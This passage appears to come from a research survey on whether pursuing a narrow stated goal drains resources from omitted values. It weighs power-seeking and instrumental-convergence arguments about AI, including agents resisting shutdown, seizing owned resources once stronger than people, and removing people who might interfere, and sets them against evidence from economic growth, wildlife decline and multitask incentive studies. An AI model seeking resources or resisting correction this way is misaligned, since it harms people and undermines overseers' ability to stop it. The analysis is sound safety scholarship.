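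Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, which makes them harder to predict. In a small case of Tarsney's argument, an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally will choose the first option, which is certain to avoid it. An agent that wants only one of the four will choose the second, since the first would give it a chance of just 1/3. Which option offers more power depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

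Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. We may not learn much from the prediction about agents in a world like today's, where nobody is close to having such power and people who seek it usually take large risks. Tarsney's defence of the default therefore depends on how strong the optimizer is compared with everyone else.

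### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to inferring that agents will probably pursue something because it would be useful to them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI system that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to start by building better technology or hoarding resources, since this would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligent system would lose little that it values by acquiring resources. But what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about its desires.

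Gallow also tests the thesis formally, using an agent whose desires are random. These desires are about complete ways the world could go, including what the agent does. Given any two options in a single decision, such an agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds some biases when there are more options or a series of decisions. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it tends to preserve its own desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

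Gallow gives a counterexample to the idea that having more choices later requires survival and resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more of its possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will tend to play, other things being equal. It is drawn to options that *could* lead to more choices, even if they are quite likely to kill it.

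Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions largely because of what they let the agent care about. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's might also care how they come about. For example, if the reef had been used to build the laboratory's walls, Gallow's agent might find a cure for cancer more desirable or less desirable, and he treats these as equally likely.

Tarsney's assumption usually fits the shared-budget premise better. If the proxy objective counts only cures, a cure scores the same whether or not the reef survives, so the optimizer will take the limestone if that helps it find more cures. Random desires are relevant to Bostrom's prediction about AI systems in general, but the designers of a cancer-curing system don't choose its goal at random.

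Whether a stated goal competes with omitted values for resources depends on what the goal is as well as on what it omits. "Deliver this milk quickly" omits almost everything people value, yet it gives the system little use for extra resources. The system would have much more reason to take what it can from the neighbourhood if the goal were "make as many deliveries as possible".

### Would the agent really be indifferent?

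Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning because he cares little for their welfare. But he objects that the regions model doesn't show that AI systems will lack concern for people. The model doesn't specify how much weight each region gets, and he expects designers to give the people's region a large weight. Easily obtained resources would then go to that region.

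The Bit Universe is a partial reply, because putting a large weight on the people's region didn't preserve the pattern 1010. To preserve it, the agent would also have to value what the people value, which is roughly what Thorstad expects of a sophisticated AI system. But then the pattern would no longer be an omitted attribute. Thorstad and the model's defenders therefore disagree more about how much training will leave out than about what an indifferent agent would do.

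In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says the argument for catastrophe must show that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. It isn't enough to show that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would seek some of it. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

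Competition for resources can do harm well short of human extinction or disempowerment. An AI system could destroy a reef, for example. Someone who rejects the argument that AI would cause human extinction may still have to accept that omitted values tend to lose resources.

Thorstad also thinks counting shuffled rewards is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values among these outcomes would favour a crime. This doesn't make a crime likely, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

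His other example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a big enough Dreamland, the theorems would imply that agents tend to enter it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers would have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown. If they instead say that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

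Defenders can answer some of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a system might understand human values without being moved by them. Tarsney points out that concern doesn't require a high probability, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn only against building powerful autonomous systems that maximize goals which don't capture all of human values, and they suggest designing systems that don't maximize or giving them better goals.

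They also admit that their agent is more or less omniscient, while real systems rely on approximations. A real system would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but the model doesn't show when a system of limited ability would start.

### What existing systems show

Thorstad's examples from existing AI systems are too limited to settle how much concern for people these systems gain from training. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, as in one of Russell's scenarios. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to reduce suffering and save lives.

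This exchange is a good reply to the idea that AI systems must follow instructions as literally as Midas's wish was granted, because GPT-4o supplied values that the instruction had left out. But it is weak evidence about resource gathering. A model can recognize an outrageous plan when someone describes it and still take more computing time than it needs during a long task. The exchange was also about a hypothetical situation, so GPT-4o had nothing to gain by taking anything.

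The two cases in Thorstad's paper that look most like excessive gathering come from much simpler agents. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. It kept chopping as quickly as possible in new environments and deforested them.

The agent with the keys did not behave as the theory of instrumental resource acquisition predicts. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would stop collecting them and start opening chests. This agent seems to have learned to value the keys themselves. Its behaviour suggests that omitted values can also lose resources when a system gathers things it has no use for. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

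A better test would give a language-model agent a task with known needs, such as two hours of computing time, and let it reserve more. If the agent took four hours when nobody else wanted them, this might only show that it doesn't economize. Taking four hours would be more worrying if another user had to give up two of them. Researchers could then vary how much the extra time helped with the task. An agent that gathers resources as a means to an end should take more when they are more useful, while an agent acting out of habit should take about the same amount.

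### When useful resources come from people

An AI system that wants more power or resources doesn't have to leave other people with less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has taken it from anyone else. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when the friends want different toppings and won't defer, because one person can then get their way only if the others can't stop them. Energy and land are rival goods from the start, but an AI system could collect sunlight in an empty desert without taking anything that people were using.

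When people do own something the system wants, the system may be able to buy it. The AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree, concluding from their regions model that an agent will trade with people as long as trade gains it more than force or other means would.

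Suppose the forest near the factory has an owner, who will sell the wood for 2 units of energy. Clearing the forest still uses 3 units and provides 8, so the system gains 3 units if it buys the wood. If it took the wood without permission, it would also have to spend 4 units dealing with guards and lawsuits and would gain only 1, so it buys. If it later became strong enough to overcome the same resistance for 1 unit, it would gain 4 units by taking the wood and would stop paying. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accordingly think that trade protects people only while the AI system is not much more powerful than all of humanity combined. An agent might also want to remove people because they could interfere with its plans, but that would endanger even people who owned nothing.

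Trade does even less for values that have no owner. In the example, the system gives the owner 2 units of energy for the wood and still clears the forest. The birds that lived there and the people who liked to walk there get nothing.

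## The case from economic growth

The birds in the factory example lose their forest because nobody with power over the factory wants to save the forest for them. Yet many things that factories weren't built to protect have improved since factories first appeared. Historians estimate that around 1800 about four in ten children died before the age of five. Fewer than one in twenty do now. People in rich countries also live much longer and work far fewer hours than they did then.

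Over the same two centuries, companies pursued profit and governments increasingly pursued output. The usual measure of output is *gross domestic product* (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP includes vaccine sales and workers' wages, but not the lives the vaccines save or the workers' free evenings. If we treat GDP as a proxy objective, survival and leisure are omitted attributes.

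The growth argument is that these omitted attributes rose along with output, the stated goal. If the two competed by default, two centuries of increasingly effective pursuit of output should have reduced the omitted attributes. Pursuing a stated goal therefore need not reduce the values it omits.

### How two competing goods can both rise

People who make this argument can accept that resources are limited. Suppose a village has 100 hectares of land, which it can farm for grain or leave as forest. Each farmed hectare yields one tonne of grain a year. The villagers farm 60 hectares and keep 40 as forest. They are on the Pareto frontier, because they can't grow another tonne of grain a year without clearing a hectare of forest.

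Then somebody breeds a better grain that yields two tonnes a hectare. The village now has choices it didn't have before:

| Yield per hectare | What the village does | Grain (tonnes) | Forest (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Starting point | 60 | 40 |
| 2 tonnes | Grows the same amount of grain | 60 | 70 |
| 2 tonnes | Takes more of both | 100 | 50 |
| 2 tonnes | Grows as much grain as possible | 200 | 0 |

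Villagers on the new frontier still have to give up some forest to grow more grain. But because the frontier has moved outward, they can choose to have more of both than before. Two goods can therefore compete every year and still both increase over a century.

The new grain also means the village gives up more by keeping the forest. It used to give up one tonne of grain for each hectare it spared, and now it gives up two. If the yield reached ten tonnes a hectare, keeping 50 hectares of forest would mean giving up 500 tonnes a year. With each improvement in yield, a landlord who cared only about grain would gain more by clearing the last hectare.

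The village chooses among the combinations that technology makes possible, and its choice depends on somebody's preferences. When economists find that two goods rose together, the increase reflects both technology and preferences. The growth argument is much stronger if technology caused most of the increase than if the increase depended on people who wanted both goods and could insist on them.

### What rose with output

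In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) measured several of the omitted goods at once by combining consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into a single figure for each country's welfare. The figure is a *consumption equivalent*, meaning it expresses the value of longer lives or more free time as an amount of extra consumption. They began with detailed data on a few countries, then used broader data to cover many more.

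Welfare was highly correlated with GDP per person, but the two often differ by a lot. Western Europe is considerably closer to the United States in welfare than in GDP, and emerging Asia has caught up less in welfare than in output. An earlier abstract of *Beyond GDP?* attributes the low welfare of many African and Latin American countries partly to shorter lives and greater inequality. It also reports that rising life expectancy has added to welfare growth in recent decades.

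This correlation arises partly because consumption makes up much of GDP and is also one of the four components of the welfare measure. The measure also leaves out wildlife and the climate, so it could not have shown a decline in either.

In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, Pritchett and Lewis (2022, revised March 2026) find that GDP per person statistically accounts for nearly all the variation between countries in basic material wellbeing. They report that this holds for any measure that covers basics and not luxuries, draws on several areas of life and weights them in a defensible way.

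A graph in Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* compares GDP per person in 2018 with an index of nutrition, basic medical care, water, sanitation, shelter and safety. The index rises steeply with income among poor countries, then flattens. At around $40,000 per person, extra income makes almost no difference.

The graph flattens because most of the gains come from moving people out of poverty, and once nearly everyone has clean water, a country cannot get much more of it. The graph therefore provides little evidence about what will happen to other values when an already rich country becomes ten times richer.

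Business Fights Poverty, an organization that works with companies on poverty, accepts the link between growth and basics but objects to relying on GDP alone. Aggregate income can rise while some people's lives get worse, and it doesn't show how people experience poverty, how poverty varies between groups or which constraints limit people most at a given time.

Pritchett (2024) finds equally strong links for poverty and for broad measures of social progress. He holds that high income is empirically both necessary and sufficient for high material wellbeing, and calls this "a fact, but not a theorem". Growth might have failed to deliver these things, so the strength of the link has to be measured. Anyone who wants to apply the link to a different kind of economy, such as one that AI systems run, needs to know what made it hold in this one.

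Leisure and output compete for the same hours, because a worker usually produces nothing during an hour off. Full-time workers in the industrial countries of 1870 often worked around 3,000 hours a year. The average is now roughly 1,400 in Germany and 1,800 in the United States. As workers came to produce more per hour, they took part of the gain as higher pay and part as free time.

So an omitted good can grow even when it competes directly with the stated one. But falling hours show that nobody was maximizing output. A system with that goal would have given workers only as much rest as they needed to work well, and used every gain in productivity to produce more. Workers wanted time off, and they got it through bargaining, strikes and legislation.

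### Cowen on wealth and plural values

The economist Tyler Cowen turns this history into a philosophical argument in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). People care about many things, such as health, beauty, justice and knowledge, and disagree about how to weigh them, so it is hard to say which of two societies is better when each has more of some of these things and less of others. Cowen argues that a society many times richer than another will tend to have more of nearly all of them, so the disagreement about weights matters much less.

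Small differences in growth rates eventually produce large gaps between economies. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 3% is about 19 times as large. Cowen concludes that people with very different values should agree on the importance of sustained growth.

However, Cowen proposes maximizing "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP alone. Wealth Plus also counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the benefits people get from the environment. He also requires growth to be sustainable and to respect basic human rights. Each of these conditions either adds something that GDP omits to the goal or protects it with a rule. His argument therefore supports pursuing a broad goal within limits much more than it supports pursuing a narrow goal without limits and expecting everything else to follow.

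He also assumes that a rich society's wealth belongs to people who hold those plural values. They spend some of their money on hospitals, music and national parks. If an AI system owned the wealth and wanted only more steel, it would use its wealth to get more steel, even if it became 19 times richer.

### Drexler on a thousand times the resources

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) asks what would happen if advanced technology suddenly gave humanity a thousand times as many resources. Fighting over them might then seem silly, because cooperation would be a safer way for nearly everyone to become much better off. A later article with the same title applies the idea to AI. It argues that if the parties understand in advance how vastly resources could grow, this can weaken their incentive for conflict, even though they still have to divide those resources.

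Suppose two countries have one unit of resources each, and either could start a fight that would leave the winner with 1.9 units and the loser with 0.1. Assume that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 1 to 10 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A country should then expect to gain from fighting only if its chance of winning is above about 78%.

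Now suppose AI will increase the total from 2 units to 2,000, and the countries can agree to take 1,000 each. A country would then need more than a 93% chance of winning to prefer a fight, because victory would only double what it expects to get, while defeat would leave it with almost nothing.

This result depends on how the countries value extra resources. A country that valued every extra unit as much as the one before would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50%, with or without AI. Growth would not make it less likely to fight, because what it could win would grow as fast as what it could lose. People usually value each extra unit less than the one before. For example, a second house is worth less to its owner than the first. An AI system that maximizes a count of something may come closer to valuing every unit equally.

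The two countries also have bargaining power, since each can resist an attack or reject a bad deal. As with trade, a deal between them protects a coral reef only if at least one of them cares about the reef.

### What fell while output rose

The best-documented losses are in wild animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Protecting Our Planet*, an account of the same research. Their share of the total weight has dropped from about half to about a twentieth.

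So the total grew enormously while the part that nobody was trying to increase shrank. The estimates for the nineteenth century rest on limited data, but the decline is large enough that it would still be clear even if they were off by a good deal. A count of extinct species would miss most of this decline. Marine mammals, for example, have lost about 70% of their biomass since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out.

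Some of the loss came before modern growth. Wild mammals have declined by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years, according to the research site Our World in Data, and part of that decline happened before anyone farmed, so people can take resources away from an omitted good even when the economy isn't expanding.

Another way to measure the pressure on wildlife is to ask how much plant growth people leave for other species. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated this for 1910 to 2005. They used a vegetation model to calculate how much would grow each year if people had never altered the land. They then added up two amounts:

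- the plants that people harvest, burn or feed to livestock
- the growth that the land loses when fields and buildings replace more productive natural vegetation.

Together these rose from 13% to 25% of potential plant growth, while world population grew about fourfold and economic output grew 17-fold.

Both sides can use these numbers. The plant growth people took per dollar of output fell from 2.5 kilograms of carbon to 0.3. Without that improvement, the economy of 2005 would have needed about twice as much plant growth as all the world's land could provide. Most of the improvement came from economies relying less on food and timber, though higher crop yields also helped. In the rich Western countries, the share of plant growth that people took rose from 18% to 23% by the 1980s and then levelled off. The village's option of having more grain and more forest has some real counterparts.

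Worldwide, though, output grew 17-fold while efficiency grew only about eightfold, so people took twice as much from the land. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that the share might reach only 27% to 29% by 2050 if past trends in efficiency continue. But a new use for land can cancel decades of efficiency gains. If people also started growing large amounts of plants for energy, the share could reach 44%.

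*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 19% in 2020. It uses a different vegetation model, so the lower number doesn't mean that people now take less. The measure can also improve while wildlife is harmed. In the paper's data, the world's cropland as a whole now produces more plant growth than natural vegetation would in the same places, which counts as an improvement. But Matej and colleagues note that such high growth generally comes from heavy use of irrigation, fertilizer or pesticides, which harms wildlife.

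The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany makes a broader assessment. It tracks nine *planetary boundaries*, which are limits on processes such as climate change and ocean acidification. PIK considers the Earth system safe within these limits. In September 2026, its *Planetary Health Check 2026* reported that people had crossed seven of the nine, and that all seven were further past their limits than ever before. Only the ozone layer and the global level of airborne particles had improved over the past decade. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, adds that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the condition of living ecosystems, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic substances such as plastics. The recovery of the ozone layer has also slowed.

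The broadcaster DW reports that three boundaries had been crossed in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. These figures make the decline look somewhat faster than it was, because scientists had not yet quantified every boundary in 2009. A crossed boundary is also a judgment about risk, so it doesn't measure how much of what people value has already been lost. Still, it would be hard to argue that these attributes have risen along with GDP.

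### Did people with money and votes want them?

One explanation for the difference is that the people who wanted the goods that rose had the power to get them. Parents bought better food and medicine for their children, and voters supported governments that built sewers and paid for vaccination. Workers wanted shorter hours and had some power over employers and legislators. On this view, GDP had little to do with which goods rose. It grew because people were getting richer, and they used their money and votes to get things that GDP doesn't count.

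This also explains the ozone layer's recovery. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to the PIK assessment, attributes the recovery to an international ban on the chemicals that were destroying the layer. The ozone layer has no market price, and companies were making money from those chemicals, but people who feared the consequences persuaded governments to act.

Wild mammals seem to be a counterexample, since plenty of people want whales and elephants to survive, but that wish is hard to act on alone. Someone who buys beef gets the beef, whereas protecting a whale benefits everyone who wants it to live, including those who paid nothing, so most people pay nothing and hope that others will. Demand for a good protects that good only if it influences someone who can decide what happens to it. People who will have to live with the climate of 2100 have even less influence,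 because many of them are not yet born.

### Did production need them?

Another possibility is that output depended on the goods that rose. A child who survives can grow up to be a worker, and a healthy worker produces more than a sick one. This would be the most comforting explanation for anyone worried about AI, because even a system that optimized only for output would look after people's health.

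One explanation is that economic growth favors whatever helps production. This accounts for some of the history, but it fits several cases badly. Retired people contribute little to GDP, yet they live much longer than they used to. Leisure beyond what workers need for rest lowers output, but it has also increased. Farming depends on fertile soil and a stable climate, and people have damaged both.

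Being useful can even put something in danger. The nineteenth-century economy relied on whale oil for lamps, which is why people killed so many whales. Usefulness protects something only when it is worth more intact than used up and the people using it can't simply move on to the next one.

Being useful protects something only until a cheaper substitute appears. Krausmann and colleagues report that before 1950, 15% to 20% of Austria's agricultural land went towards feeding draft animals. The animals received this much land for as long as their work was worth more than their feed. Fossil-fuelled machines then replaced them, and farmers could use the land for something else.

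Human workers could be in a similar position if AI systems learned to do their jobs more cheaply. An output-maximizing system would then have no productive reason to keep them healthy. People would still have claims on resources that don't come from their usefulness to production, including property, votes and the affection of other people.

### Did the losers use land that nobody owned?

The need for land and the lack of an owner are better treated as separate possible explanations for why some goods declined. Cattle, sheep and pigs need huge amounts of land, yet the biomass of domesticated mammals has increased by about 400% since 1850, according to the Weizmann Institute's account. Farmers own these animals and profit from feeding them. Whales use no land, but marine mammals still lost most of their biomass.

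Data from Africa also suggest that losing land to farms and cities is only part of the problem. *Energy flows reveal declining ecosystem functions by animals across Africa* estimates how much food energy passes through wild birds and mammals compared with historical levels. These were the results for different kinds of land:

| Kind of land | Energy flow, compared with historical level |
|---|---|
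| Settlements | 27% |
| Cropland | 41% |
| Unprotected land that people have not transformed | 67% |
| Strict protected areas | 88% |
| Africa as a whole | 64% |

Animals on cropland fared much worse than those in strict protected areas. But converting land to crops and cities accounted for only 25% of the total decline, because so much of the continent is rangeland or close to its natural state.

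Hunting is one example. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is more than half the estimated weight of all mammals in the region's forests in 2000, and hunting of medium and large mammals is probably unsustainable. Where anyone can hunt, a hunter who spares an animal may only be leaving it for the next hunter. Someone with the sole right to hunt there would have a better reason to let the animals breed.

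Protected areas can preserve wildlife, as ownership can. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* covers 73 sites in a dry tropical forest region of South America. The average weight of medium-sized and large mammals at a site fell from about 390 kilograms in historical times to about 90. The sites with the most remaining mammals matched existing protected areas. Protection may not explain all of this, since governments often put parks in remote places that few hunters would visit anyway.

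Ownership isn't enough either, because it protects what the owner wants from a resource, which may be only a small part of what other people value about it. A cattle farmer, for example, has a reason to keep many cows but not necessarily to give them good lives, so the number of cows can rise while their welfare falls.

The demand explanation therefore fits best, as long as it includes control over resources. Most of the goods that rose had somebody who wanted them and could direct resources towards them, such as a parent with wages, a worker with a union or a government with a treaty. Land matters because it is scarce, and without an owner nobody has the power to refuse. Health rose partly because it is useful to production, but such usefulness protects a good only temporarily.

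### An optimizer that nobody can correct

The history of growth is good evidence that an omitted value can compete with a stated goal for the same resources at one moment without losing out permanently. People gained leisure time even though leisure competes directly with work for hours, and rich countries stopped taking a larger share of plant growth while their output kept rising. A capable AI system might expand what can be produced much faster than people have.

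Economic growth is much weaker evidence about which point on the new frontier such a system would choose. No real economy has worked like the landlord who cares only about grain. Economies are made up of people who already want survival, free time and many other things that GDP omits, and who can spend money, vote, strike or quit to get them. Even a government obsessed with GDP has to deal with these people. When output has started to damage something they cared about strongly enough, they have often been able to push back.

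This pushback is a form of correction, much like the repeated revision of the objective that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. It lets an economy with an incomplete measure of success do well for a long time. The past two centuries would be a reasonable guide to an economy in which AI systems did most of the work, provided people still owned the proceeds and could change what the systems were doing. That history would tell us little about a powerful system that pursued output for its own sake and that nobody could stop.

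The goods that had few effective defenders are a closer comparison for that kind of system. Wild mammals, for example, lost about 70% of their biomass in 170 years, even though hardly anyone wanted them gone and many people were fond of them. The comparison is inexact because people never came close to maximizing anything at the animals' expense, and a system might do more damage if it had no fondness for animals, or less if it had little use for their habitat.

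The recent history of marine mammals also shows how much depends on correction. Their biomass has risen moderately in recent decades. Whales were as valuable in 1900 as in 2000 to people who wanted to watch them, but by 2000 most governments had agreed to stop commercial whaling.

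## The case that many goods draw on separate budgets

Whales needed a treaty because whalers and whale-watchers wanted the same animals. Many other pairs of goods don't seem to conflict. A town can hold more chess tournaments without catching fewer fish, and a child who learns to read usually gets better at history too. Proponents of the growth argument accept that stated and omitted goods compete, but look for ways both can rise. People who believe in separate budgets deny that most of these goods compete. They expect pursuing a stated goal to leave most omitted goods unaffected and to raise some of them.

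The two-budget recommender showed that two goods could have separate budgets. Whether any particular pair does is an empirical question. Economists have studied a version of it for decades, because employers can pay for the work they can measure but worry about what happens to the work they can't.

### Effort on two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave economists their standard model of this problem. One of its examples is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which tests measure well, or higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and *t*₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), such as tiredness and lost free time. Each unit of effort brings a reward of *a*₁ for basic skills and *a*₂ for higher-order thinking. If we leave out luck in measuring performance, the teacher chooses the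 efforts that maximize *a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*.

Suppose the employer raises the reward for task 1. The effect on task 2 follows in four steps:

1. At the teacher's best choice, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it earns. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of one more unit of effort on each task, then *C*₁ = *a*₁ and *C*₂ = *a*₂.
2. When *a*₁ goes up, so does *t*₁. This follows from the assumption that *C* is strictly convex, which roughly means that extra effort becomes more and more costly.
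3. The reward for task 2 is the same as before, so *C*₂ has to be the same as well. For small changes, this means that *C*₁₂Δ*t*₁ + *C*₂₂Δ*t*₂ = 0.
4. Therefore Δ*t*₂ = −(*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)Δ*t*₁.

*C*₂₂ is positive, so the direction of the change depends only on the *cross-derivative* *C*₁₂, which measures how much an extra unit of effort on task 1 adds to the cost of further effort on task 2. As long as the teacher does some of both tasks, effort on task 2 falls if and only if *C*₁₂ is positive, in which case economists call the tasks substitutes. If *C*₁₂ is negative, effort on task 2 rises, and economists call the tasks complements.

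A simple cost function shows the size of the effect. Let *C* = ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + *c*·*t*₁*t*₂, so that the cross-derivative is just *c*. Solving the two conditions in step 1 gives *t*₂ = (*a*₂ − *c*·*a*₁) / (1 − *c*²). Now keep the reward for task 2 at 1 and raise the reward for task 1 from 1 to 2:

| Cross-derivative *c* | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 2 | 0.67 → 0 |
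| 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 → 3.33 | 2 → 2.67 |

The three teachers get the same rewards and differ only in how hard it is for them to combine the tasks. One stops teaching higher-order thinking, one teaches the same amount of it as before, and one teaches more.

The reward of 1 for task 2 doesn't have to be money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. An AI system that places no value on task 2 would have a reward of zero for it. With *c* = 0, it would put no effort into task 2, whatever the reward for task 1. With *c* = −0.5, its effort on task 2 would go from 0.67 to 1.33, but only as a by-product of task 1. Separate budgets can therefore protect things that already exist, like a forest, or that others supply, but they give an indifferent system no reason to produce anything new.

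*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI systems. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. Focusing on the measurable task "may degrade performance on the unmeasurable", which happens in the model when the tasks are substitutes. Making room for other drivers slows the car down, so these two tasks are probably substitutes, with a positive cross-derivative.

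### Where unrewarded work got worse

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5% of the products for quality and didn't record who had made them. In one round of six to eight hours, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and in another, the worker got only an encouraging letter. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and traced each defect to a worker.

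Among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97% compared with the letter. But defects were rare. Across all workers, they averaged 1.2% of possible mistakes in the rounds with the letter and 1.6% in the rounds with the bonus, so the number of good products still went up.

Speed and care were substitutes because they used the same seconds of a worker's time. The workers had plenty of slack, since the letter alone raised their output by about a fifth. The slack didn't protect quality, because cutting corners was a less tiring way to meet the target than working harder with the same care.

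Workers normally paid a piece rate (a fixed sum per unit) produced only 3.7% more with the bonus, and their defects did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence that speed and care have separate budgets. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already near the limit of what they could produce, so the bonus changed little. Their model also predicts that a piece rate lowers quality, so some of the decline in quality may have happened years before the inspectors arrived.

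It also mattered whether anyone could see the quality. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment that paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster and their recommendations to the editor got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Being watched works like a reward for the unpaid task, so two tasks can still compete even when observation keeps the competition from showing.

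American nursing homes are a similar case without bonuses. In 2002, the government began publishing scores for some aspects of their care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published aspects improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Consumers became sensitive to the published scores, which gave the homes a reason to raise them. Lu found no evidence that the homes cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have shifted existing staff and attention towards what the public could see. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that homes also improve in several core areas for an official inspection, but that nearly all of the improvement disappears as soon as the inspection ends.

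### Doctors with a long list of targets

The losses were smaller in the United Kingdom, where a national scheme introduced in 2004 linked as much as a quarter of family doctors' income to targets. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices to track 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities. They projected the trends from before the scheme and compared the projections with what doctors did under it.

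In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities beat their projections, while the unrewarded ones matched theirs overall. By the third year, unrewarded measurements, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below projection. They were still improving, but more slowly than before. A researcher who stopped after the first year would have concluded that the budgets were separate.

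A later review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the type of activity made the difference. Among the same 19 unrewarded activities, the typical shortfall after three years was 4.3 percentage points for simple procedures such as measurements and only 0.2 points for treatments. Extra measurements take up appointment time that the rewarded activities also need. Many of the unrewarded treatment indicators were about not prescribing something unsuitable, such as antibiotics for a cough, and that takes much less time.

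Ho and colleagues also describe "halo effects". When the scheme paid doctors to advise some patients on smoking, other patients tended to get more of this advice too. A doctor in the habit of asking some patients about smoking can easily ask others, so the paid and unpaid advice were probably complements.

The scheme started everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it for comparison. Some of the shortfall may come from projecting a trend that was too steep to last. The typical gain for rewarded activities also fell, from 6.1 points above trend after one year to 0.7 after three. Still, Doran and colleagues found that the unrewarded activities did significantly worse against their projections than the rewarded ones, as one would expect if the two competed for doctors' time.

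### Where untested subjects improved

The best evidence for separate budgets comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) randomly assigned 300 rural primary schools to three groups of 100. In the first group, each teacher could earn a bonus for improving their pupils' scores in maths and language. In the second, bonuses depended on the whole school's results, and the third had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

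After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The average of these gains would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Pupils were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although their teachers earned no bonuses for those subjects.

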